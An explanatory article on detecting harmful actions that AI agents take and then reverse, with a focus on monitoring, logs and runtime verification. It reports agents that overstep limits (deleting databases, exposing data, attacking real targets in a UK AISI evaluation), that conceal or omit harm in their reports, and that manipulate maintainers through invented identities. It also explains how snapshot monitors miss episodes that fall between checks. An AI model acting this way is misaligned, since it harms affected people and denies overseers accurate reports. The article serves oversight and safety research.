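# Detecting short-lived, self-correcting harmful actions by deployed AI agents

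## What a short-lived, self-correcting harmful action is

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. People use agents to write software, make purchases and compile research, often without approving each action. Agents make mistakes, and sometimes they do things that nobody permitted. Some of the resulting harm remains until a person finds it. In a transient episode, however, the agent undoes its harmful actions within seconds or minutes, and the system looks normal to anyone who inspects it afterwards.

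### Traces, logs and monitors

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal, chooses an action, gets a result, and chooses its next action based on everything so far. A trace is the time-ordered record of one run. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, defines a trace as an opening observation followed by a repeating sequence of recorded reasoning, action and new observation. The recorded reasoning is text that the model produces before it acts. It is often the best clue to why the agent acted, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cautions that it does not always match the reasoning that actually led to the action.

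Computer systems also keep logs, which are running records of events. The most useful kind here is the effect log, in which a system outside the agent records changes made to it. For example, a storage service can list every change to a folder's permissions, with the time and the account responsible. A trace covers what the agent tried to do and what it got back, but the effect log, which the agent does not write, shows what actually changed.

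A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks harmful. It may do this while the agent works or later, from the record.

### A folder left open for four minutes

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to get a failing software test to pass. The test fails because it has to fetch a file from a storage folder of customer invoices, and the folder is private. At 14:00 the agent makes the folder public, and the test passes. At 14:03 the agent writes in its recorded reasoning that customer files should not be open to everyone. At 14:04 it makes the folder private again. In its closing message, the agent reports that the test now passes but does not mention the folder.

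In an episode like this, onset is when the harm begins (14:00), recognition is when the agent notices it (14:03), and reversal is when the agent undoes the action (14:04). Disclosure is when the agent tells someone, which never happens in this example. The duration is the time from onset to reversal, which is four minutes here.

Suppose an engineer checks the work at 15:00. She finds a private folder, a passing test and a completion message that is true but incomplete. None of these shows whether anybody downloaded the invoices between 14:00 and 14:04. A stranger with the address, or a program that scans the internet for open folders, may have copied all of them, or nobody may have. The folder would look the same in either case, and a completion message cannot settle the question, as *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) points out about agents that change lasting records.

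Residual harm is the harm that remains after the reversal. Closing the folder stops further downloads but does not delete copies already made. The same four minutes of exposure can therefore leave no residual harm or a great deal, depending on who visited the folder.

Researchers have mostly studied these moments in errors, which need not harm anyone. Duan and colleagues define an error as an incorrect system state that may lead to a failure of the service the user wanted. In one of their traces, an agent is looking up a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. It recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens the Delta site at step 8. The trace has an onset, a recognition and a recovery, but the only damage is a few wasted steps. Findings about such errors show how agents behave after a mistake,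 but not how often agents cause harm.

The example also measures time in steps, as is usual in this research. The number of steps is a fair measure of how many chances a monitor has to react. But clock time matters more for the invoices, because one slow step can leave a folder open for minutes.

Not every episode has all four moments, and their order can vary. Duan and colleagues mark recognition only where the agent acknowledges the error or takes an action plainly aimed at correcting it, and they accept that some errors disappear during ordinary work without either sign. In the folder example, only the 14:03 remark shows that the agent noticed a mistake. The effect log would be identical if the agent had intended from the start to close the folder once the test had passed. Disclosure can also come before the reversal. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark in which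 agents resume work just after an error, counts a recovery as complete only if the agent tells the user (in tasks that involve one), but the agent can do so before or after the fix.

### Five cases that are easy to confuse

The simplest case is an error that the agent repairs and reports. In one error that Dokme and colleagues describe, an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line. The action returns a success message, which gives the agent no hint that anything went wrong. If the agent then switches roaming off and tells the customer, the customer can check the bill. Some effects may remain even after the agent has repaired and reported the error. In a set of retail and airline tasks, the same researchers record effects that the agent's tools cannot undo, such as price differences, as "residuals".

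If the agent switches roaming off without telling the customer, it has silently repaired the error. The phone line is in the same state as before, but the customer has no reason to look for a charge. The public folder case is another silent repair. Silence alone is weak evidence of bad intent, since an agent may omit the error from its message simply because the message is about the task.

A reversal meant to hide the act can look much like a silent repair from outside, but it is different. For example, the agent might open the folder, send the invoices to an outside account, close the folder and then delete the log entries. Closing the folder limits the damage, while deleting the entries only removes evidence. This difference is a usable test, but it does not always establish the agent's intent. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites,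 report says* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into Australian government websites, used temporary email addresses to hide their activity and tried to erase traces of it. The cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

Sometimes a forbidden attempt has no effect. For example, the agent asks the storage service to make the folder public, the service rejects the request, and the folder stays private. As Dokme and colleagues write, "a failed tool call is not a state change". A blocked attempt has no onset, duration or residual harm, so it is not a transient episode. It is easy to mistake for one because the trace contains the same command in both cases and only the storage service's reply differs. The company can still learn something about the agent from the attempt.

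Finally, a repair may not last. The agent closes the folder at 14:04, runs the test again at 14:20, sees it fail and opens the folder a second time. Agents also undo their corrections of ordinary errors. In one of the environments that Dokme and colleagues used, agents did this in 13 of the 84 runs in which they had corrected an error with the help of repair guidance. Duan and colleagues count a recurrence after a verified recovery as a new event, but they count several failed attempts at a repair as part of the event already under way. By that rule, the two openings of the folder are separate events, and a reviewer who stops reading at the first reversal will miss the second event, which may still be going on.

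### Actions with no way back

All of this assumes that the agent can undo what it did. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours (Farrant, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, but it could not reverse the deletion. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account from the cloud provider Railway, confirms that the command ran at once "with no way to undo it". Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

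The agent's command destroyed the storage immediately because it went through Railway's programming interface, which had no delay. Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, already held deleted storage for 48 hours before destroying it. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the programming interface now has the same 48-hour window, so the same deletion today would leave time for a reversal.

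Dokme and colleagues examined 30 recorded runs state by state to find the exact point at which repair became impossible. They could identify that point for nine errors, and in all nine it was the erroneous action itself. Another 14 errors were still repairable when the run ended. The sample is small and comes from simulated tasks, but it suggests that many errors either remain repairable for a long time or are irreparable immediately. A monitor that reacts after the action can help only with errors that are still repairable.

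### False alarms, missed incidents and precision

A monitor can make two kinds of error: false alarms, where it flags harmless activity, and missed incidents, where it does not flag a harmful episode. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that flags every change to a folder's permissions will miss few exposures, but its precision will be poor because people often make folders public for good reasons. Staff who receive mostly false alarms may stop reading them carefully.

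Whether an alarm counts as real is partly a matter of choice. Duan and colleagues test programs that predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will recover from it by itself. They report precision for errors that the agent does not recover from. An alarm about the public folder would count as a mistake on that measure, since the agent did close the folder. For someone concerned about the invoices, the alarm was correct at 14:01 and stayed correct after 14:04. Precision figures from studies with different targets are therefore not comparable.

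### Whether a reversed action deserves attention

Some of these episodes matter for the residual harm alone. If a competitor downloaded the invoices at 14:02, the agent did not help the customers by closing the folder at 14:04, and nobody will warn them unless somebody discovers the download.

An episode is also evidence about how the agent behaves. The agent in the example changed the permissions on customer data to get a test to pass, which shows the same disposition whether or not an outsider opened the folder. Other fields routinely collect this kind of evidence. Ezell and colleagues note that formal reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents, and that investigators use both to find root causes.

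An agent that undoes one harmful action may not undo the next, or may take its next shortcut on a system that has no undo. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that agents reliably reverse their mistakes. It tested six agents that operate computers through the screen, starting each from a state that its own earlier failure had produced. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered completely in at most 7.7% of cases. The test starts only from runs that had already failed, which leaves out the slips that agents correct easily, so this figure is not a general rate of recovery.

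The opposing view is based on those easy slips. Most of what an agent does wrong and then corrects resembles the flight search more than the folder, and opening an incident file for each case would waste effort and make the serious ones harder to find. Duan and colleagues found that agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help, and they recommend saving intervention for errors the agent is unlikely to fix. They add that outside help may interrupt a recovery in progress or arrive after the agent has fixed the error.

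This seems right for ordinary errors, but it does not carry over easily to harms. Duan and colleagues weigh the chance of recovery against the delay and expense of letting the agent run on. With a public folder, waiting leaves the contents exposed for longer. A monitor that predicted the agent would close the folder, and so did not intervene, would have been correct, but the invoices would still have been exposed.

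The objection is stronger against the word "incident". Ezell and colleagues adopt the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI incident is an event that leads to actual harm, such as injury, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or damage to property, and an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The mistyped flight search is neither. A blocked attempt to publish the invoices is at most a hazard, and so is a folder that was open for four minutes but that nobody visited. If someone did copy the invoices, there is a strong case for calling it an incident. The engineer at 15:00 cannot tell whether there was an incident until she finds a record of who opened the folder.

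## How often agents undo their own errors, and whether they say so

Agents often undo ordinary errors within a few steps. A few studies look at damaging mistakes, and in those the agents repair much less and often don't mention the damage.

### Mistakes on the screen

The flight search on Delta's website comes from ReInBench, a dataset in which Duan and colleagues marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces. In 986 of the traces, an agent operates a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard, for example to edit a spreadsheet or move information between applications. These agents run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. In the other 273 traces, an agent running on GPT-5 works on websites.

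Two language models annotated the traces independently, and three researchers then checked every annotation. The researchers could see the models' labels as they checked, so their judgments were not fully independent of the models. Each error has a written criterion for what the trace must show once the problem is gone, and the error counts as recovered at the first step that meets it.

On the desktop, the agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors, or 54.8%. On websites, they recovered from 66 of 201, or 32.8%. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. These medians exclude the 678 errors that were still unresolved when the trace ended. Including them would make the typical duration much longer.

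The gap between the two settings does not show that websites are harder, because the web agent used a different model and different software. Its traces also contain no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence to confirm a recovery.

Agents usually noticed an error about one step after making it, but the time from noticing it to fixing it varied more. When a desktop agent visibly noticed an error and went on to fix it, the fix came within two steps of noticing it in 73.3% of cases.

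In 172 of the 725 recoveries, nothing in the trace shows that the agent noticed the error. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps switching between two product pages, although it already knows that one product is too expensive. It eventually picks the other product but never remarks on the loop. A monitor that looks only for admissions or deliberate corrections would miss about a quarter of the recoveries.

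Recovering from one error also doesn't reliably predict how the rest of the run will go. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, but in only 18.0% of runs where they recovered from some, about the same as when they recovered from none (20.6%). After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. That may be because they had learned from the first recovery, or because some types of error are easier to fix.

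All four models date from 2025 or early 2026, and current models may recover more often. Among the desktop agents, the recovery rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. More importantly, most of these errors, like the one in the flight search, harm nobody, so the figures don't measure how often agents undo harmful actions.

### Mistakes that change stored data

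Dokme and colleagues report far lower figures from SecondChance, their benchmark for recovery. They had ten open-weight models attempt a large number of simulated tasks. These included customer service for phone and bank accounts (with another model playing the customer), scripted requests that change an application's data, and errands across personal apps. The researchers then selected 129 errors from these attempts and saved the state of the system immediately after each one.

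Agents running on twelve models then resumed work from the saved states, producing 5,760 continuations. Each continuation had one of four levels of help: none, a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of the mistake, or a repair plan. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a repair plan. Across all models, the rates were about 2% and 5%.

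These figures differ from ReInBench's partly because the two benchmarks define recovery differently. ReInBench counts an error as recovered once the local problem is gone. For a complete recovery, SecondChance also requires the agent to finish the task and leave protected data intact. In the customer service tasks, the agent must also tell the customer about the error, follow the company's policy and make no false claims. With repair plans, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 customer service errors, but none counted as a complete recovery because it never fulfilled the customer's request.

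However, the stricter definition does not explain most of the gap. Even when only corrections are counted, GPT-6.1-sol fixed just 21% of errors without help, and the twelve models together fixed about 2%.

The results also depend on the choice of errors, all of which changed stored data and left something to repair. The researchers proved that the available tools could not fix 15 of the 129 errors, and they could not establish whether a fix existed for another 57. For 37 errors in the customer service and scripted tasks, they had shown that a fix was possible by carrying one out beforehand, but nine of the twelve models corrected none of these without a repair plan.

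Most agents in SecondChance also inherited another model's work, so they had to find a mistake in a history they had not produced. Some of the models are small, which probably lowers the average further. The experiment does not separate these influences, but it shows that knowing about an error is rarely enough to correct it. In the customer service tasks, agents corrected 9 of 455 runs without a notice of the error, 11 with a notice, 14 when the mistaken action was named, and 54 when they were given a repair plan.

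Making the folder public in the earlier example is more like a SecondChance error than a misplaced click, because the agent gets no hint of the mistake, whereas a misplaced click often shows up in the next screenshot. If this comparison is fair, agents probably leave such changes in place much more often than ReInBench suggests.

Checking only whether the task succeeded would miss many lasting errors. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained.

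Corrections do not always last. Agents with repair plans later undid 4 of 58 corrections in the customer service tasks and 1 of 26 in the personal apps, smaller shares than the 13 of 84 in the scripted tasks. In a separate test, the researchers' software corrected the error before the agent resumed, and agents undid this correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

### Repairs that do damage

Sometimes an agent causes harm by trying to fix an error. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write and run short programs. Such a program might add an item to a shopping cart, create a delivery address and then place an order. If it crashes while placing the order, the first two changes have already taken effect. The agent receives an error message, rewrites the program and runs it again, which may add a second item and create a duplicate address.

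Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in AppWorld, the same simulated apps that Dokme and colleagues used. They sampled 200 cases in which a program crashed and might have partly taken effect, then replayed each run and compared the database before the crash, after the crash and at the end. In 143 cases, they could confirm that the program had partly taken effect and judge what the agent did next. In 30 of those, the agent went on to do harm, which they define as making a change that the user's task did not allow. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate the rate at 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

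Twenty of the 30 agents duplicated something, such as an order. Four destroyed existing data, for example by emptying a cart the user already had. The other six made a new change that was wrong, such as ordering a product the task did not call for. A simple check for repeated commands caught 75% of duplications across the whole sample but only 41% of all harm, mainly because an agent can delete something for the first time without repeating a command.

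The agents almost never repaired this damage. Including cases where the researchers could not confirm a partial effect, 51 continuations contained a harmful action, and the damage was gone by the end of the run in only two of the 51 (about 4%).

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how often agents reverse harm, and it is a weak basis for generalising. Every case began with a crashed program, the confirmed ones came mostly from a simulated shopping app, and no real customer was involved. More than half of the 143 cases came from one model, gpt-oss-20b, and most of the rest came from models released before 2025. None of these studies measures how often deployed agents undo harmful actions, so neither the 4% nor ReInBench's 54.8% should be used as an estimate of that rate.

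Public reports contain few clear cases in which an agent's attempted repair became the main harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sorted 199 reported agent incidents by cause and put only two in this category. It assigned each incident only the cause closest to the agent's decision, so a failed repair may have played a smaller part in others.

An agent can also "repair" work that was correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks. In each one, the agent either completes work correctly or takes over correct work from an earlier session. The agent is then told, in a message or a file, that this work caused a later problem. It has evidence that the work is correct, but it cannot reach the system that holds the facts needed to settle the matter. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask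 for those facts.

Across 14 models, the share of runs in which agents damaged the correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). In one task, an infrastructure manager wrongly blames a fault on the approved certificate that lets a website accept encrypted connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would cut off encrypted connections, then removed it. Three other models kept it and asked the certificate provider to check.

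Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.66% of runs. In more than half of those runs, it had first cited the evidence that supported the work.

These results suggest that sending a monitor's alarms straight to the agent is risky, because a false alarm might lead it to reverse something that was correct. Mao and colleagues did not test alarms from monitors, and some of their accusations came with pressure from a manager, so a neutral alarm may have a smaller effect. They found that, for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, a rule requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent reversed verified work cut the share of damaged runs from 41.89% to 13.15%. Blocking destructive commands whenever the recent trace looked like a false confession cut it to 10.82%.

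They also affect how an investigator should read an effect log. If an agent reversed an earlier change, that change was not necessarily wrong. In the certificate case, the harm began with the removal, even though the removal looks like a correction.

### Whether agents report what they did

Dokme and colleagues scored disclosure separately from correction. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its customer service runs. No other model did so in more than 6% of its runs, even after a notice that an error had occurred.

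Repair plans changed this, partly because they reminded agents when to involve the customer. With a plan, six models told the customer about the error in more than 60% of runs. But models that admitted an error did not always fix it. gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of runs and corrected it in none. An AI model judged whether each agent had admitted the error, and no human validated this measure, so small differences between models are unreliable.

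Wang and colleagues measured harm rather than error. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline simulations and ran current models in them. One of the incidents is the July 2025 case in which a coding agent from Replit, a software company, deleted a customer's production database. In the simulated version, the agent has to fix a bug in an application whose tests share a database with the live site. If it runs the tests to check its fix, it wipes the live records. Software then inspects the system for harm, without relying on the agent's account.

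The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of the 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and in 18 of the 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37%). A company that relied only on these messages to learn of harm would have missed those cases.

These counts combine omission with denial, and many agents may not have known about the damage, so the counts do not measure how often agents lied. An agent that does not realise its test run wiped a database, for example, cannot report the loss. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of the sessions it had already read tool output that revealed the hazard.

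The counts also provide little information about harm that an agent undoes before the session ends. The software examined files and database rows at the end of each session, along with payments, sent mail and network activity. If an agent deleted a row and then restored it, the session would probably have counted as harmless. The counts also don't measure how often agents disclose damage they have already repaired.

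*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes cases of deliberate deception. On 13 June 2026, it contained 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its permitted scope and tried to conceal what it was doing. In five, its efforts could have fooled the user even on closer review.

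None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its trace or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only incidents that somebody caught.

The 25 cases out of 44 are not a rate of deception either. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of a larger number of cheating attempts. Another 21 came from the safety reports Anthropic publishes with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. Since companies choose what to publish, METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents.

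### The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Six weeks after that copy of the catalogue, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a serious incident of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff were comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents solve security challenges, using 122 runs across seven models. They gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

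Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 of the runs, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two, both in a single run. The actions were not independent, because most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left online.

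In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent harmful files and messages to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems.

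AISI had no system monitoring the agents in real time. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They then searched the records of all 122 runs, using automated tools and expert readers, and identified the 19 actions.

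The agent's edits changed what a visitor to the project would see, but they did not prevent any of this, because the traffic had already triggered an alert and the traces were still available. Even so, some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI acknowledges that live monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the activity sooner, and is now introducing it.

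Outside experts disagreed about what the incident revealed. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026), Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared it with recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He said "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to calling the agents rogue, because the testers had asked them to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, put more weight on the agents' repeated choice of unauthorised routes.

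AISI's account supports parts of both views. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told it to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get its way). But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI also could not determine when the agent understood that its targets were real. If it believed it was in a fictional exercise, it might have edited its activity as part of the exercise. This possibility weakens the case that it intended to deceive real people, although the maintainer faced the same deception either way.

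The institute found no real-world harm from the incident. It notified GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, and contacted other affected parties. The incident was public by 5 August, when Willison (2026) linked to the report on his weblog. The conditions were unusual, so the 10 runs out of 122 are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

### Telling repair from concealment

An agent that cleans up after itself may be repairing damage or hiding it. In the public folder case, the folder's actual state was separate from the record of it. The AISI case is harder because a code proposal is both the state and the record, so removing malicious code makes the proposal safer but also makes the evidence harder to find. An investigator then has to look at the order of events and at what the agent told people.

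The timing of any challenge is especially useful for judging why an agent reversed its action. If an agent closes the folder before anyone has asked about it, fear of discovery is a less likely explanation. In the AISI case, the agent made the edits after a public challenge. It was also considering continuing under a new identity, which it would have had no reason to do if it meant to repair the damage.

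An agent that reverses an action after being challenged is not necessarily hiding something. The agents that Mao and colleagues tested often reversed correct work after an accusation. Investigators should therefore check whether the original action was wrong and whether the agent altered the record of it.

Fixing a problem before reporting it is not suspicious in itself. When Dokme and colleagues showed GPT-6.1-sol where the error was, it completed 11 recoveries in the customer service tasks, and in nine of them it corrected the error before telling the customer. This order is clearly better when a folder is exposed, because waiting for a reply prolongs the exposure. Asking first is safer when the repair could itself destroy data.

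A study of human preferences supports similar criteria. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people with programming skills to compare plans for dealing with harm an agent had caused, then derived eight criteria from their explanations. These include whether the plan addresses all of the harm, avoids new harm, communicates the problem well and respects the user's choices.

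In a larger set of 1,130 comparisons, people tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. Agreement between two people judging the same pair was low, so the criteria are better used as a checklist than as a score. The agent in the folder example would do well on speed and focus but badly on communication, and it did nothing about copies that someone might have downloaded.

The agent's remark at 14:03 does not count as disclosure, because the customers and the engineer may never read the recorded reasoning. A useful disclosure reaches someone who can act on it and gives them enough detail to do so. "I fixed a permissions issue" would be true but too vague to help much. If the agent had written that the invoice folder was public from 14:00 to 14:04, the engineer would know which four minutes of the access log to read.

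## What must be recorded for a reversed action to be seen

The engineer who inspects the folder at 15:00 can see whether it is private now, but the customers whose invoices it holds would also want to know whether it was ever public. If the agent had left the folder public, the inspection would have revealed the exposure. Because the agent made it private again, the inspection finds nothing wrong. A check of the final state misses any harm that the agent reverses before the check, however serious.

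### Checking the end and checking the whole path

The engineer's check tests only whether the folder is private at the end. The customers need the folder never to be public, and verifying that requires checking every state along the way.

| Time | Folder | Does "private at the end" hold if the run stops here? | Has "never public" held so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:59 | private | yes | yes |
| 14:00 | public | no | no |
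| 14:04 | private | yes | no |
| 15:00 | private | yes | no |

A program can check the second rule by reading the recorded states in order and storing only whether the folder has been public at any point so far. From 14:00 the answer is yes, and no later state can change it.

In runtime verification, a program compares what a system did with a precise rule. Computer scientists often write these rules in temporal logic, which adds expressions about time to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check agent behaviour, covers the two that matter most here. "Always" means a condition holds in every state from now on, and "eventually" means it holds in at least one state, now or later. For example, "the folder is never public" becomes "always, the folder is not public".

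"Eventually, the folder is private" is a weak rule, because the state at 13:59 already satisfies it. The engineer's check corresponds to "always, the folder is eventually private". No state follows the last one in a finished record, so in that state "eventually private" can only mean private now.

A company whose only safety rule was "whenever the folder is public, it is eventually private again" would approve every exposure that the agent later closed, including the one in the example. The rule is still a sensible test of whether agents clean up.

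Checking only the end state can miss harm in other kinds of work too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns against comparing only final counts, because a delayed cancellation can destroy the required result before a later change restores the count. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated robots against safety rules throughout each run. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule, depending on the control model. Some of these violations, such as pushing an object aside, may still be visible at the end of the run, but excessive force against a shelf may not be.

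Such rules need exceptions. Fan and colleagues normally limit how far a robot may tilt an object it is carrying, but they drop the limit when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack. They accept that this exception can hide a dangerous tilt at another moment, because it covers the whole run. Some tasks require an agent to publish a folder. Exempting only the named folder is safer than exempting the whole task, because the broader exception could let the agent expose the invoices without breaking a rule.

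A checker also depends on what the record contains. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran an existing checker on traces published by other researchers. Their rules require approval before a risky action. In one trace, the agent searches a database, reads from it, gets confirmation and then deletes something. The checker does not flag the deletion because the confirmation came first. In another trace, the agent sends data out with no approval recorded, and the checker flags it.

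On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, five such rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), including 79.2% of those in the banking tasks. These false alarms came from missing records rather than from the rules' logic. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so a rule against unapproved transfers flags every transfer.

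### What periodic snapshots miss

Instead of recording every state, a company can look at the system at regular intervals. Suppose a program checks the folder every T minutes and an episode lasts d minutes. The wait between onset and the next check is somewhere between 0 and T minutes, and every wait is equally likely if the onset has nothing to do with the schedule. The program catches the episode if the wait is shorter than d. When d is less than T, the probability of catching it is therefore

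P = d / T

When d is at least T, the program cannot miss it.

Hourly checks have a 4/60 chance, or 6.7%, of catching the four-minute exposure. Checks every five minutes have a 4/5 chance, or 80%, but even they would miss a ten-second exposure about 97% of the time. If agents open the folder for four minutes on ten unrelated occasions, hourly checks have about an even chance of catching at least one.

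The formula fails if the timing of episodes is tied to the timing of checks. If agents start their tasks on the hour and the program checks at half past, it will always miss an exposure confined to the first four minutes of a task. An agent that knew the schedule could also act between checks. Checking at random moments removes this problem but lowers the chance of catching an episode, because random checks sometimes leave long gaps. If random checks average one every five minutes, the chance of catching a four-minute exposure is 1 − e^(−4/5), or 55%.

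Even a check that catches the exposure is little help in determining how long it lasted. If hourly checks find the folder private at 14:00, public at 15:00 and private at 16:00, it may have been public for anywhere from a few seconds to nearly two hours.

Snapshots also overrepresent long episodes, an effect statisticians call length bias. Suppose agents cause 1,000 episodes, of which half last one minute and half last 30 minutes. Hourly checks catch 1/60 of the short ones, or about eight, and half of the long ones, or 250. About 97% of the episodes seen are long, although only half of all episodes are. The average duration is 29 minutes among those seen and 15.5 minutes overall.

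An analyst who knows how long each detected episode lasted can correct for the bias toward longer episodes by counting each one T/d times, where T is the time between checks and d is the episode's duration. With hourly checks, each one-minute episode counts as 60 and each 30-minute episode as two. The estimate is unreliable when it rests on only eight short episodes, and weighting cannot account for kinds of episodes that the checks never caught.

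Length bias can also make an agent look safer than it is. If a new model exposes folders as often as the old one but closes them in half the time, hourly checks will catch half as many exposures. Customers benefit from the shorter exposures, but the new model is no less likely to expose a folder.

An effect log records changes as they happen instead of checking for them at intervals. If a folder is exposed at 14:00 and the exposure is reversed at 14:04, the log contains one entry for each change, and it would still contain both if the exposure had lasted only a second. A log can also produce less data, since checking one folder every second generates 86,400 observations a day, nearly all of them identical.

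### What each source can show

The agent's closing message is the easiest source to read, but agents often leave damage out of it. The trace is more complete, and in the folder example it would show both permission changes.

A trace has one entry per action, but a single action can do many things. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's private access keys and uploads them to an outside server. The trace shows one successful command and no sign of the keys or the server. If the script also opened a folder and closed it again, the trace would still show only that one command.

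A trace can also appear to show a change that never happened. Gao describes an agent asked to close a support ticket for a user called alice. The agent first tried to close it under the name "audit". The system refused, and digital fingerprints of its data taken before and after the request were identical. The agent then used the right name and closed the ticket. The final state doesn't show the first attempt, but anyone counting requests would count it as a change. An accurate account needs the request, the refusal and the unchanged state.

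The effect log shows what state the folder was in, but not whether anyone downloaded the invoices, because copying a file doesn't change the folder. For that, the engineer needs an access log, which records who read what. Access logs are usually much larger than logs of changes, and they raise a privacy problem because they also show what employees and customers have been reading. A company could limit both problems by logging reads only in folders that hold sensitive data.

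Recording at the operating-system level captures some of what programs do that the trace misses. AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records network traffic and system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server). The recording covers the agent and every program it starts, and it does not rely on the agent's cooperation. In the stolen-keys example, this record shows the script opening the key file and then connecting to the outside server.

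Bühler and colleagues separate obligations, which an agent should meet at some point, from prohibitions, which it must never break. An agent has until the end of the run to meet an obligation, but a single system call is enough to break a prohibition, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the breach.

They first tested the system on ordinary tasks, running three models three times on each. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers then read the system-level reports and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88 (18%). In six (7%), all with the same model, the agent had read the files used to grade it. A combination counted if any of its three runs showed the behaviour, so these are not rates per run. Most of the unrelated activity was fairly harmless, such as an unrequested web search. The result is better evidence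 of how much activity tests can miss than of how often agents do harm.

The second test used five attacks, each a malicious script among the task's files. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy flagged 14 of the 18. AgentSpy raised no alarm in the other seven runs or in 25 comparison runs without the malicious instruction. All four misses came from one attack, in which the script added an attacker's address to a code project's settings. No rule applied because the change stayed inside the agent's permitted workspace and the agent never sent anything to the address. With only five attacks tested, the 78% detection rate is weak evidence of how well AgentSpy detects attacks in general.

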